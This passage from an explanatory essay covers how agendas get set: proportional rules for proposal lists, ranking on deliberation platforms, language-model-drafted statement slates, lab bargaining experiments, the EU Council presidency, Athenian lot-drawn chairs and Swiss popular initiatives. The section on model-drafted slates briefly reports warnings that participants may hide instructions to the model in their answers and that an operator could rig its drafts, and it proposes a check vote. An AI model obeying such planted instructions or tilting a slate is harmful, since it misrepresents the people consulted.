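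For the list A1, A2, A3, B, C, each member of the majority can pay a quarter to each A and keep a quarter. Everyone else pays a half and keeps a half. Each A receives 15, B and C receive 10 each, and A4's supporters hold a reserve of 15, which is below 20. If B were missing, its twenty backers would hold 20 and the accounts would fail. If an authority published such accounts with the ballots, outsiders could check a list without trusting whoever drew it up.

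### Gaming the rule and falling through it

Under a popularity ranking, the majority can take another place with each near-copy of A that it signs. If every place uses up 20 signatures, a sixth copy gains the majority nothing. Where people may sign only once, copies can keep a proposal off the list. If B's backers split evenly between B and a near-copy, each version gets ten signatures and both miss the threshold, so an opponent might post the copy on purpose. An official could merge the two versions, but would then hold agenda power by deciding which differences matter and how to word the result. If people can sign both versions, no one needs to merge them.

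But unlimited signing lets the same twenty people get any number of proposals past a threshold. Giving everyone a single unit of support, as in the accounts above, prevents this, but it also gives people a reason to hide some of what they support. If one of B's backers also signs A1 and the organiser counts her signature there, B has 19 left and misses a strict threshold of 20. She would have helped B by hiding her support for A1.

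Whoever sets the number of places on the list also sets how large a group must be to claim one. With five places, a group needs a fifth of the people, and with ten it needs a tenth. A longer list gives smaller groups a place but takes longer to read. Janssens and Van De Putte examined 19 online consultations and found a median of 628 proposals. The smallest number was 83, which they think is already too many for a typical user.

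If 100 people are filling five places, a group of 19 with a shared proposal is too small to claim one. Flanigan and Volić describe a slightly lower threshold, the *Droop quota*, which is common in elections where voters rank candidates for several seats. For n people and k places, it is n/(k + 1), rounded down, plus one, which gives 17 in this example. Six groups of 17 would need 102 people, so no more than five can qualify. A smaller group can join others behind a broader proposal, but it then gives up its own wording. The organiser could also fill some places by lot, but this may pick proposals that hardly anyone supports.

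Animals, small children and people not yet born cannot sign a petition, so no threshold helps them, however much a decision affects them. A law could reserve a place on the list for them and appoint a trustee to fill it. Whoever chose the trustee would then have some control over that place, and the beneficiaries could not complain.

### Sorting on online platforms

Few people scroll past the first page of a platform, so most proposals can go largely unseen even when the platform accepts all of them. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) compares the algorithms that decide "who says what when" on such platforms to the rules of order in a parliament.

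Janssens and Van De Putte compared eight platforms that governments, cities or political groups use. They found no agreed way of sorting, and usually no stated reason for the method chosen. By default, Adhocracy+ and Your Priorities sort by date, Decidim and Parta sort at random, and Consul combines several factors. Six of the eight let users sort by number of approvals. Only LiquidFeedback sorts proportionally, and its developers switched to that method after having problems with approval counts.

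Sorting by date gives people a reason to post copies every other day, or to wait until just before the deadline. Sorting by approvals can keep popular proposals at the top, since a proposal that few people have seen cannot collect many approvals. It also places proposals backed by minorities far down the list. Suppose 45 users approve ten proposals of type x, 35 approve ten of type y, and 20 approve ten of type z. If the list is sorted by approvals, the first z appears in 21st place. A proportional order begins x, y, x, y, z. An order that aims for *coverage*, meaning that as many users as possible find something they approve near the top, begins x, y, z.

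Janssens and Van De Putte prefer coverage while people are still discussing, because a minority's argument deserves a hearing however small the minority. They think the order of a shortlist for a meeting or a vote should reflect the size of each group. The distinction is sensible, but their case rests on democratic theory and studies of search engines. Nobody has yet run systematic experiments on how sorting changes a deliberation.

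In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how many people a ranking leaves out. They used discussions of American campus protests on Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on each other's, and selected eight comments for each of ten questions. Choosing the most approved comments met the standard of justified representation on only three questions and left 18% of users with no comment they agreed with. Ranking comments by a "bridging" score, the lowest approval rate among left, centre and right users, met the standard on five questions and left out 15%.

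When Revel and colleagues required justified representation, those shares fell to 5% and 4%, and the selected comments lost only about 5% or 6% of their original score. The requirement needs no information about anyone's politics or background, because the groups emerge from the votes. But the researchers were re-ranking old data, in which each participant had voted on only a few comments and software had inferred the other votes. It is also unclear whether n should include every user of a platform or only those who saw the post, and the choice affects which groups are large enough to have a claim.

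### Slates drafted by a language model

All these rules choose among proposals that somebody has already written. If twenty people would agree on a text that nobody has drafted, justified representation does not entitle them to have it listed. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to extend the guarantee to every statement that could be written on a topic. Related systems draft one consensus statement for a whole group, whereas this method produces a short slate of statements that may contradict each other. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes it as the only such method at the time with a provable guarantee of representation.

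Participants first explain their views in their own words. For 100 people and five statements, the process then runs as follows:

1. The model drafts the statement that would get the highest possible rating from its 20th most favourable reader.
2. The model predicts how each person would rate that statement.
3. The statement joins the slate, and the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings leave the pool with that statement assigned to them.
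4. The process starts again with the people who remain, until the slate has five statements.

Fish and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *balanced justified representation*. No group of 20 or more people can find a statement that all of them would rate at or above some level while all of them rate their assigned statements below it. Suppose such a group existed, and consider the first member to leave the pool. The whole group was still in the pool that round, so the model could have drafted a statement that at least 20 people rated at or above that level. It drafted the statement with the highest possible 20th-highest rating, so the 20 people who rated that statement highest all rated it at or above that level. She was one of them and was assigned that statement, which contradicts the assumption.

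The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best statement. The model must also be able to use the views of enough people at once. In the example, no process can guarantee representation if the model can draft from the views of only 16 people at a time. But if opinions are not arbitrarily complicated, random samples are enough, and the sample size does not depend on the size of the population.

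For a revised version of the paper, Fish and colleagues tested the process in August 2024 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They collected views on abortion from 100 US residents. The model's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. It was poor at identifying which people could agree with each other, so the researchers grouped people with a separate clustering method and used the model for the writing.

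They then showed the five statements to 100 new people and matched 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But a slate that the same model wrote from a single prompt did almost as well, with 78. The trial is good evidence that five statements can represent most people's views on a divisive subject, but weaker evidence that the elaborate process is needed.

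Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, studied how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If its predicted ratings can be wrong by one level and its drafts win only 80% of the support that the best draft would, the guarantee covers groups of 25 instead of 20. It also applies only if each member would gain more than two levels. They also proved that no process using the same imperfect answers could do much better.

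They replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit, so that a group's share of the text matches its share of the people. They reason that if nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, a slate that gives both equal space can mislead readers. That matters for a summary of opinion, but equal space for a minority option does much less harm on a ballot, where people choose among the options.

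In tests on three sets of drug reviews and one city consultation, their slates scored 10% to 40% higher on average than those from most other methods, including a single prompt. The guarantee did not hold exactly in practice. Between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they sampled would have given some group a valid complaint, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods. However, GPT-4o produced the scores, and nobody asked the people who had written the reviews for their own ratings.

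More recent work replaces the participants with simulations of them. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study a chatbot that answers contentious questions by consulting a few simulated people. Each simulated person has one unit of support to give, and the method gradually lowers the standard for what counts as support until enough people have support left to fill each place. For a list of ten that represents 8 billion people, they estimate that a random sample of roughly 9,000 is enough if a group needs 13% of the population, instead of 10%, to be entitled to a place. Their own formula gives about 16,000 for that margin, which is still very few compared with the population.

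In their tests, this method represented the simulated population more often than random selection or ordinary clustering did, but it failed more often as the list grew from three places to ten. They suspect that errors in predicting what each simulation would have answered affect smaller groups more. They measured success against the simulations' answers, so the tests don't show how well the lists represent real people. There would be nothing to check a simulation against if it stood for beings who have never expressed a view.

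Whoever runs the model could also tilt its drafts or predictions. Fish and colleagues warn of biased models and of participants who hide instructions to the model in their answers. For important decisions, they suggest a final vote in which participants rate the slate alongside statements that other participants wrote. The organisers would adopt the slate only if the ratings showed that none of those statements gave a group of 20 a valid complaint. This requires another round of voting and cannot detect a good option that nobody thought of, but it could expose a slate that the model's operator had rigged, provided someone else collects and counts the votes.

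## Random and rotating proposers in the laboratory and in office

According to the theorem on known turns, the first proposer should be able to keep a whole prize for herself if the group knows who will propose next. This assumes that people can work out several rounds of bargaining in their heads. In the laboratory most people could not, and the colleagues the proposer was supposed to exploit did better as a result.

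### When nobody can tell who is weak

Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, tested the prediction on 195 students at the University of California at Irvine and 72 at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where students score higher in mathematics. Groups of three divided a prize by majority vote in games of one, two or three rounds. A game ended as soon as a proposal passed, and if every proposal failed, the members received fixed default payments. Students played 15 or 20 games, each time in a new group. The results below come from the second half of those games, when students knew the game well.

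In the one-round game, the proposer and one colleague each had a default payment of 5% of the prize, and the other colleague had a default of 90%. The proposer should offer 5% to the colleague with the 5% default, whose vote is cheaper, and keep 95%.

In the two-round game, the first and second proposers each had a default of 5%, and the third member had 90%. The third member was nevertheless in a weak position, because in round two the second proposer would win the first proposer's vote by offering 5%, keep the rest and leave the third member with nothing. The third member should therefore accept almost any offer in round one, which lets the first proposer keep essentially everything. In the three-round game all the defaults were zero, and a first proposer who knew who came next should again have been able to keep the whole prize.

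In the table, the "share kept" columns give the average share that first proposers tried to keep when they made an offer only to the weaker colleague. The "equal offers" columns give the proportion of all first offers that split the prize equally among the people they included. The three-round figures are for games in which everyone knew that someone else would propose next.

| Rounds | Share kept, theory | Share kept, Caltech | Share kept, Irvine | Equal offers, Caltech | Equal offers, Irvine |
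|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95% | 77% | 70% | 15% | 14% |
| Two | 100% | 69% | 56% | 25% | 51% |
| Three | 100% | just over 50% | just over 50% | 60% | 83% |

Equal offers often split the prize between only two people. In the three-round games in the table, 77% of first offers at Caltech and 52% at Irvine still gave one member less than 5% of the prize. Complexity helped the proposer's partner more reliably than it helped the person left out.

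At Irvine the researchers also varied what students knew about the next proposer in the three-round game. Some groups knew who it would be, some knew one person it would not be, and some knew nothing. In theory the first proposer should get 100% when the next proposer is known, 67% when nothing is known, and 92% when one person is ruled out, or 54% if she is that person. In the proposals that passed, first proposers received between 41% and 44% in every version. Caltech students played only the version with a known successor, so nobody has tested whether better reasoners would exploit the extra information.

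Agranov and colleagues attribute the results to the difficulty of working out who is weak. When proposers at Irvine made an offer to a single colleague, they chose the stronger one 1% of the time with one round and 66% of the time with two, because the 90% default misled them. At Caltech the error rate rose from zero to 12% and then 25%. Voters also became confused. In one-round games, members in a strong position were much more likely to reject an offer of a given size. In three-round games at Irvine, a member's true position had no measurable effect on her vote. Instead, voters punished unequal offers, which they had not done in one-round games.

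A proposer with no liking for fairness would also move toward an even split under these conditions. Suppose she has no idea what a colleague will accept, and treats every minimum from zero up to some limit of at least one half as equally likely. An offer of x then passes with a probability proportional to x. If she expects to get d when her offer fails, success gains her 1 − x − d. The product x(1 − x − d) is largest when

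x = (1 − d)/2.

A proposer who expects nothing if the offer fails should offer half, and one who expects 20% should offer 40% and keep 60%. The students' votes support this. Given those votes, proposers would have earned the most from a three-round offer that let them keep 53% at Caltech and 51% at Irvine.

However, the games also differed in their default payments. The short games displayed very unequal defaults, while the three-round game started everyone at zero, which may have made equal treatment look natural. This difference cannot fully explain the increase in equal offers, because at Irvine they had already risen from 14% to 51% in the two-round game, where the defaults were as unequal as before.

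### Amendments and private talk

An earlier experiment compared two ways of handling a proposal. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) had groups of five students in Pittsburgh divide $25 by majority vote, up to fifteen times. Every member was equally likely to propose, and the money shrank by a fifth each time a proposal failed. Four groups voted on each proposal immediately. In the other four, a second member drawn by lot could call the vote or offer an amendment.

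Proposals under the two rules were similar at first but later diverged. In the last five divisions, proposers who faced an immediate vote asked for $9 to $10 on average, and those who faced a possible amendment asked for $6 to $7. With an immediate vote, 65% of proposals left two members with no more than $2 between them, compared with only 4% when amendments were possible. Amendments caused some delay, since about a quarter of those divisions went beyond the first round, compared with 4% of the others.

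Even without amendments, proposers fell far short of the $17 predicted by the standard formula, which assumes that they can buy two votes for $4 each. Voters in this experiment rejected every first-round share below $4 and accepted nearly every share of $5 or more, which suggests that they used an equal fifth as a rule of thumb.

To see whether experience would bring proposers closer to the formula, Frechette and colleagues ran three more sessions of 25 divisions and added a graduate student who followed a computer program. The other students knew that someone was following a program, but not who or what it aimed for. The program made three proposals at or near the predicted division, with $4 or $4.50 for each partner, and all three failed. It also proposed three times to keep $15 and give two partners $5 each, a split that passed every time but that no student ever proposed. Student proposers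 did ask for more over time, averaging $12.05 in the last three divisions, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the program's example from that of extra practice.

Communication among members can also change how much the proposer gets. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes five-member committees whose members could exchange messages before each proposal. Under majority rule, members mostly wrote to the proposer in private and named the lowest share they would accept. In effect they bid against each other for a place in the majority, and the proposer's share rose significantly. Under unanimity rule, members talked mostly in public and about fairness, and the results became more equal.

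The same pattern appears when each division that passes becomes the status quo for the next round. In one theoretical solution, each randomly drawn proposer takes everything. In three-person groups this almost never happened, and fewer than a third of the results shut one member out. Private messages raised that proportion to nearly half, while public messages almost eliminated such results. A lottery for the chair may therefore help weaker members less if the chair can negotiate with each colleague separately.

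### Keeping the chair

In most of these games, proposers cannot use their position to stay in it. *Persistence of power* (Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman, 2020) compared 54 students in New York who played a version that allowed this with 51 others whose proposer changed by lot. Groups of three repeatedly divided 200 tokens, and members could message each other. In the first version, a proposer whose plan passed stayed on for the next division if a majority voted to keep her.

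When proposers could stay in the chair, the same person held it through all of the first four divisions in 91.7% of cases, compared with 8.8% under the lottery. First proposers who could stay earned 355 tokens on average, while those who faced a new draw earned 265, almost exactly a third of the total. Under the usual assumption that members ignore the past, being able to stay should be worthless, because the others would vote out every successful proposer to get a chance at the chair in a new draw.

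The proposers stayed in power by being dependable. A proposer who shared with one colleague chose the same colleague next time in about 90% of cases, and usually offered the same share. Of the plans that passed at once, 72% included all three members under the lottery, but only 42% did when the chair could stay. Those outside the alliance then often received nothing for the whole series. The experiment supports rotation more clearly than any of the one-off games, because it changed only the rule for choosing the next proposer.

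Long tenure is also common outside the laboratory. The researchers counted 63 changes of Speaker in the US House of Representatives since 1789, and at most 25 of them could have followed a loss of support in the Speaker's own party.

### Unequal chances and contests for the chair

A lottery need not give everyone the same chance of proposing, and in a short game a better chance can in theory lower a member's expected earnings. Suppose three people must divide €60 by majority vote within two rounds, and their chances of proposing in each round are 36%, 33% and 31%. Whoever proposes in round two can keep everything, so in round one a member's vote costs €60 multiplied by her chance of proposing in round two. The person with the 31% chance is therefore the cheapest partner and the person with the 36% chance the most expensive, so neither of the others would include the latter. Expected earnings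 are €14.90 for the member with the 36% chance, €19.80 for the one with the 33% chance and €25.30 for the one with the 31% chance.

When 198 students in Amsterdam played four versions of this game, the member with the best chance of proposing earned at least as much as the others in three of them. Proposers often chose the more expensive partner. The penalty appeared only when a computer replaced the second round with a simple draw for the whole €60. In that version, average earnings were €20.20 for the member with the best chance and €22.33 for the member with the middle one. In every version, most students were willing to pay for a particular role, and more than 70% of those who paid chose the best chance of proposing. The students seem to have assumed that the right to propose was an advantage without working out how it would affect their earnings.

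People also waste resources competing for the right to propose. In *Competing for Proposal Rights* (Baranski and Reuben 2023), 240 students in Bogotá formed groups of three to divide 320 tokens. Each member first spent between 10 and 100 tokens of their own, and their chance of proposing equalled their share of the group's total spending. These chances lasted for the whole game in some groups and only for the first round in others. This made no difference to how much people spent, although it should have made a large one.

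The voting rule did matter. Students spent 32.4 tokens on average under majority rule and 23.8 under unanimity, a difference of 36%. A repetition with 216 students in Valencia gave 41.2 and 29.3. Yet majority-rule proposers in Bogotá kept only about 38% of the prize, when theory put their share at about 70%. A proposer received roughly 124 tokens and each colleague 98, so the chair was worth about 25 tokens more than an ordinary seat. The three members together had spent 97 tokens to compete for it, 30 of them compulsory. (The spending was not a complete loss to the individual, since proposers tended to give more to colleagues who had spent more.)

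Under unanimity, students wasted less in the contest but took longer to agree. Only 42% of groups agreed in the first round, compared with 76% under majority rule, and once students had experience, the total waste was about the same under both rules. By contrast, the theory in *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (Fu, Wu and Zhu 2024) favours letting the winner of such a contest decide alone if the organisation values the effort that the contest draws out. An equal lottery avoids the waste of a contest because nobody can improve their chance of being drawn.

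### What good advice could change

Frechette and colleagues list the students' lack of advisers among the limits of their experiment, since real politicians have expert staff. An AI system can instantly work backward through a three-round game and tell each member how strong her position is. This suggests that good AI advice could remove the complexity that protected weaker players, though none of these experiments tested this.

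In the three-round games, an adviser who knew how students voted would have told a proposer to offer one partner nearly half. Many proposers did this anyway, so advising only the proposer would have changed little. Advising the voters too would change more, because a weak member would learn that she could expect nothing from the next round and might then accept a small share now.

The one-round games suggest how far this could go. The students in those games understood their positions without help, and in the proposals that passed, proposers received an average of 70% of the prize at Caltech and 61% at Irvine. Those shares are well above the ones in the three-round games but well below the predicted 95%. Some resistance to low offers would probably remain even with good advice. Advisers might strengthen it by helping weaker members agree on a minimum offer and stick to it. But a company that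 supplied everyone's adviser could persuade a member that she was weak when she was not.

### What a divided sum leaves out

In these games everyone wants the same thing and an equal split of $25 is easy to identify, but a choice among moral or religious outlooks has neither feature. A law that permits abortion and one that forbids it have no obvious midpoint, and people may refuse to compromise on such a matter whatever they are offered in return. Someone who loses a laboratory game is also only a few dollars worse off after an afternoon, so her reaction is weak evidence of how she would respond if her outlook lost its place in decisions meant to last for centuries.

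Letting a committee divide money as well as choose a policy can change the policy it chooses. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports on three-person committees whose members each wanted a different point on a single scale. When they could decide only the policy, theory predicted the median member's choice. When they could also divide a sum of money, the two members at the ends could strike a deal without her, and the average policy moved toward one end, as theory predicted. With money to divide, the committees also passed their first proposals more often and were generally better off overall. Experiments in which people only divide money can't show which policies they would trade away.

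The games also left out the admissibility test. Students could propose any division of the prize, and the experimenters carried out whatever passed.

### Six months in the EU chair

A different country takes over the presidency of the Council of the European Union every six months. In the Council, ministers from the 27 member states amend and adopt EU laws together with the European Parliament. The presiding country's ministers and officials chair most Council meetings and the working parties that prepare them. They decide how often each group meets and what it discusses, draft compromises, and negotiate with the Parliament on the Council's behalf. Foreign ministers have a separate chair, and the heads of government have had their own president since 2009.

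The order is public years ahead. Ireland holds the presidency in the second half of 2026, and Lithuania follows in January 2027. With 27 members, each country gets a turn every thirteen and a half years.

A known order is exactly the problem in the theorem on bargaining, but the presidency controls much less than a laboratory proposer does. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near monopoly on proposing laws, so a presidency mainly chooses which of the Commission's drafts to push forward. Most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population, and ministers often look for wider agreement than that. Ministers can also amend a compromise they dislike, and their governments will keep negotiating with one another for decades.

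In *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency* (2003), the Swedish political scientist Jonas Tallberg disputed the long-held view that the rotating presidency was a responsibility without power. He distinguished three things a chair can do: raise new issues, give existing ones more or less weight, and keep issues off the agenda. Germany did the third when it held the presidency in the first half of 1999. Its car makers objected to a draft law that would make manufacturers pay for recycling old cars, and Germany used the presidency to postpone the decision. Rotation limited the delay, since the Council adopted its position in July, the month after Germany's turn ended. The law passed in 2000.

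Later studies measured the chair's influence across many cases. Frank Häge, in *The Scheduling Power of the EU Council Presidency* (2017), measured attention by the time working parties spent in meetings, and found that presidencies shift it between policy areas. Robert Thomson, in *The Council Presidency in the European Union* (2008), compared what governments wanted from disputed laws with what the laws finally contained. Governments that held the presidency when the Council took its decision tended to get results closer to their own position. Timing could explain part of that link, since a presidency can speed up the laws it already likes and leave the rest to its successor.

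These effects are real but much weaker than the dictatorial power that theory allows a proposer in a simple game. The closest match in the laboratory is a group that meets repeatedly, changes its proposer and allows amendments, and such groups also tended to share widely. The students at Irvine had to guess which colleague was weak, but a presidency can ask each government in private. Tallberg points out in *The Power of the Chair* (2010) that chairs of international negotiations learn in confidence what each party would accept, and that they can use this knowledge both to find an agreement that nobody else could see and to pick the version that suits them best.

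### A chairman for one day

In classical Athens, the chair served a much shorter term and was not named in advance. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fourth-century BC work from Aristotle's school, describes the procedure. Fifty members of the Council of 500, all from one of the city's ten tribes, handled daily business for a tenth of the year. Each day they chose one of themselves by lot as chairman. He served for a night and a day, keeping the state seal and the keys to the temples that held the public money and records, and could not serve again. Since each group of fifty was on duty for about 35 days, roughly seven councillors in ten would have held the post during their year.

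In the fifth century BC the chairman also presided when the assembly met. In the best-known case, in 406 BC, angry citizens wanted to condemn a group of generals with a single vote, although the law entitled each of them to a separate trial. The historian Xenophon writes in one work that Socrates was chairman that day and refused to put the motion to a vote, but in another that he was the one member of the presiding committee who refused. The vote went ahead, and Athens executed the six generals who had come home. A chairman for a day could object to an unlawful motion, but he could do little to stop a determined majority.

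By the middle of the fourth century the Athenians had divided the work further, so that the councillors who prepared the business no longer presided over the debate. Whenever the Council or the assembly met, the daily chairman drew nine presidents by lot, one from each tribe except the tribe on duty, and one of the nine took the chair.

Under this arrangement, nobody could court or bribe the next chairman before the draw, a feature that is desirable in bargaining theory for dividing a prize. Too few records of votes survive to measure whether it changed what Athens decided. The draw also covered only a small part of agenda power. The chairman ran the meeting, but the Council as a whole had usually set the agenda beforehand.

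## The Swiss popular initiative: who sets the agenda and who gets the law

Swiss citizens who collect 100,000 signatures can force a national vote on an amendment to the constitution. Parliament may advise voters to reject the proposal and offer an alternative alongside it. Parliament cannot change the proposal's text, and can keep it off the ballot only by declaring it invalid. Citizens have had this right since 1891, and according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss direct democracy works*, no other country holds as many popular initiatives. Switzerland therefore has the longest national record of a government having to share the right to propose.

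### From committee to ballot

An initiative starts with a committee of 7 to 27 voters, who write the text. According to *Eidg. Volksbegehren*, a guide from the Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei), officials then translate the text, check the form of the signature sheets and make sure the title is not misleading and does not advertise anything. At this stage, nobody rules on whether the content is lawful.

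The committee then has 18 months to collect its signatures. Supporters write their names by hand, sign, and add their date of birth and address. Municipal officials check each entry against the electoral register, and the Chancellery makes the final count. A committee may submit a general request and leave the drafting to parliament, but none has done so since 1980.

Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025), a fact sheet by the staff of the Swiss parliament, sets out the later deadlines. Parliament has 30 months from the submission of the signatures to decide whether the initiative is valid and whether to recommend it. It can take another year if one chamber supports a counter-proposal. The vote follows within 10 months, or up to 16 in years with a federal election. If every stage takes the maximum time allowed, an initiative reaches the ballot 76 months, or more than six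 years, after its launch.

To pass, an initiative needs a majority of all votes and a majority in most of the cantons, the 26 member states of the federation. Six cantons have half a vote each and the rest have one, which makes 23 cantonal votes, so an initiative must win at least 12. The rule gives people in small cantons extra weight, but according to Swissinfo, only two initiatives have won the popular vote and lost on the cantons, in 1955 and 2020.

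Once an initiative passes, parliament usually has to write a law to carry it out. This gives the losing side another chance to weaken it, as parliament did with a 2014 initiative against mass immigration. Parliament has less room to do this when the initiative's text is precise. In March 2024 voters approved an extra monthly pension payment each year, which will cost more than 4 billion francs a year at first. In November 2026 they rejected a tax rise meant to help pay for it. Pensioners will still get the payment from December (Le News, *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise and back easing of arms export*, 2026), so parliament has to find the money elsewhere. American officials, by contrast, can often stall a successful initiative by withholding funds.

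### How many succeed

By the end of 2021, Swiss citizens had voted on 226 initiatives and accepted 24, according to *Die politische Zahl* (2022) from Année Politique Suisse, a yearbook of Swiss politics. Only four of the 24 won in every canton. The most popular initiative, which made the national day a public holiday, won 84% of the vote in 1993.

Swissinfo counts 26 successful initiatives up to 2024, 14 of them in this century. On 29 November 2026, voters approved a ban on noisy fireworks, which brings the total to at least 27. Citizens launched only 25 initiatives between 1891 and 1930, but have launched more than 40 in each decade since the 1970s.

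One likely reason is that the signature requirement has shrunk relative to the electorate. In 1891 a committee needed 50,000 signatures, between 7% and 8% of the roughly 650,000 voters, all of whom were men. By the mid-1970s, population growth and women's suffrage had reduced that share to little more than 1%. The Swiss introduced the 18-month limit in 1976 and doubled the requirement to 100,000 signatures in 1977. That is about 1.8% of today's roughly 5.6 million voters, a quarter of the original share. Collecting the signatures is harder than this comparison suggests, because committees had no deadline before 1976.

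### Parliament's counter-offer

Parliament can answer an initiative with a counter-proposal. A *direct* counter-proposal is an alternative constitutional text that goes on the same ballot. An *indirect* one is usually an ordinary law and does not go on the ballot alongside the initiative.

Until 1987, voters could reject both an initiative and Parliament's direct counter-proposal, but they could approve only one. Suppose 35 of 100 voters liked the initiative best and the counter-proposal second, 25 had the opposite order, and 40 wanted neither. The initiative got 35 votes and the counter-proposal 25, so both failed, even though 60 voters preferred either one to the existing law. Parliament could therefore defeat an initiative by offering something similar. Voters may now approve both texts and answer a further question about which should take effect if both pass.

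Under the new rule, a committee may change the law more with a moderate initiative than with an extreme one. Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100, with the current law at 20 and the median voter at 50, and parliament prefers the current law. An initiative at 75 would beat the current law because it is 25 points from the median voter, while the current law is 30 points away. But parliament can answer with a counterproposal at 26, which is only 24 points away, and win the deciding question. If the committee had proposed 55, parliament would have had to offer at least 46. This example ignores the cantons and assumes that everybody knows what voters want.

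Indirect counter-proposals work more like a bargain. Parliament can pass a law that takes effect only if the committee withdraws the initiative or voters reject it. The committee may withdraw at any time until the government fixes the date of the vote. Since 2010 the committee has also been able to withdraw on condition that the law survives any referendum its opponents call.

The fact sheet from the Parlamentsdienste lists what happened to the initiatives that parliament dealt with between December 2007 and March 2025. Its figures add up to 101 cases.

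| Parliament's response | Withdrawn | Rejected at the vote | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a counter-proposal | 21 | 9 | 8 | 38 |
| Without a counter-proposal | 8 | 52 | 3 | 63 |

Committees withdrew more than half of the initiatives that drew a counter-proposal, compared with about one in eight of the others. After eight of these withdrawals, voters decided on a direct counter-proposal alone, and they accepted seven. All nine initiatives in the first row that failed at the vote had drawn an indirect counter-proposal, which could still become law. Up to 29 initiatives that never passed may have changed the law through a counter-proposal, compared with 11 that won outright.

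These figures do not show how much each committee obtained. Parliament might have passed some of the laws anyway, and opponents could still challenge them in a referendum. The success rates also do not reliably show how a counter-proposal affects an initiative's chances, because parliament has most reason to offer one when it fears the initiative will pass.

The threat of a vote works only if the initiative's committee is willing to go through with it. Le News' *Swiss voters to decide on fireworks ban* (2026) reported in June that the animal welfare campaigners behind the fireworks initiative had turned down a compromise from parliament and insisted on a national vote. In November they won 59.8% of the vote and every canton. Reuters' *Swiss vote to ban noisy fireworks* (2026) reports that opponents had called the plan an attack on individual freedoms.

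A committee can accept parliament's offer and withdraw its initiative, which cancels the vote, without consulting the 100,000 people who asked for it. Each signature sheet contains a clause that allows this. So between the launch and the ballot, a group of at most 27 people holds a good deal of agenda power. It chooses the wording, and it alone decides whether parliament's offer is good enough.

### Whose concerns reach the agenda

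Initiatives might mainly serve people with the money and education to organize them. *Unequal Representation and Direct Democracy* (Wagner, 2021) tested this by comparing what different groups of Swiss people wanted with what the government and initiative committees later proposed.

Wagner collected 399 questions from more than 60 surveys, nearly all from 1987 to 2017. Each question asked whether people supported a specific change in national policy. For the 277 questions with usable data on household income, he estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. For all 399, he also measured support in the lowest, middle and highest fifths by education.

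He then checked whether anyone had put the change on the national agenda within four years, and who did so first. If a government bill followed an initiative on the same issue, he credited the initiative. After he removed questions on matters already in progress, 361 remained, 245 of them with income data.

The table converts Wagner's estimates into a common measure. Each number is the factor by which ten extra percentage points of support in a group multiplied the odds that an issue would reach the agenda by that route rather than not at all.

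| Group | Government bill first | Initiative first |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| Middle income | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| High income | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Lowest education | 1.34 | 1.24 |
| Middle education | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Highest education | 1.84 | 1.32 |

Government bills followed the wishes of rich and highly educated people most closely. Initiatives followed the middle-income group most closely and the high-income group least. The middle and top education groups had almost the same influence on initiatives. However, the gaps between groups in the last column are small and, taken alone, could be due to chance.

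Comparing the middle-income and high-income groups directly gives a clearer result. Wagner held average public support constant and looked at what happened when the two groups disagreed. If support was ten points higher in the middle-income group, the government took up the issue first in about 1% of cases and an initiative did so in 14%. If support was ten points higher in the high-income group, the government came first in 18% of cases and an initiative in 4%.

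Initiatives also raised many issues that had little support in either income group. They can therefore bring a minority's concern to a vote, although the proposal will usually lose.

Wagner calls the person with a middle income the median voter, but that person need not hold a middle opinion. The mix of survey questions may also matter, because pollsters chose them for their own reasons and cultural topics outnumber economic ones. Wagner's method gives every question the same weight, whether it concerned a major reform or something few people cared about.

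### Who gets the law

Wagner used the same questions to find out which changes became law or policy. Only 10% did within four years, compared with 13% to 59% in similar studies of five other countries. Those studies used different questions, but the low Swiss figure fits a system in which citizens can block laws as well as propose them. Opponents can force a referendum on most new laws by collecting 50,000 signatures.

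A change that 20% of the public favoured had a 0.7% chance of happening, while one that 80% favoured had a 36% chance. Very few changes happened when a majority opposed them.

Support from the rich mattered more. A change had a 62% chance of happening if 90% of the high-income group wanted it, compared with 41% if 90% of the middle-income group did. When Wagner held the views of the rich constant, more support from the middle group did not raise the chance of change and may have slightly reduced it. He found the same pattern for education. Some proposals became law when most of the best educated fifth supported them and most of the least educated fifth opposed them, but none did when the two groups' positions were reversed.

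These estimates depend on limited disagreement, since support in the low-income and high-income groups differed by only nine points on average across the 277 questions. When Wagner added questions about public spending and vaguely worded ones about national security, the rich and educated still had an advantage, but the differences were no longer statistically significant.

Initiatives broaden the agenda, but the resulting laws still favour the same people as elsewhere, partly because most initiatives fail and parliament still shapes most laws. Swissinfo's *Swiss direct democracy found to better reflect what citizens want* gives two more reasons. The first is that campaigns cost money, and the business federation Economiesuisse has reportedly won 90% of the referendum campaigns it has led. The second is that, on average, slightly fewer than half of eligible voters vote, and people with less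 education vote much less often than others.

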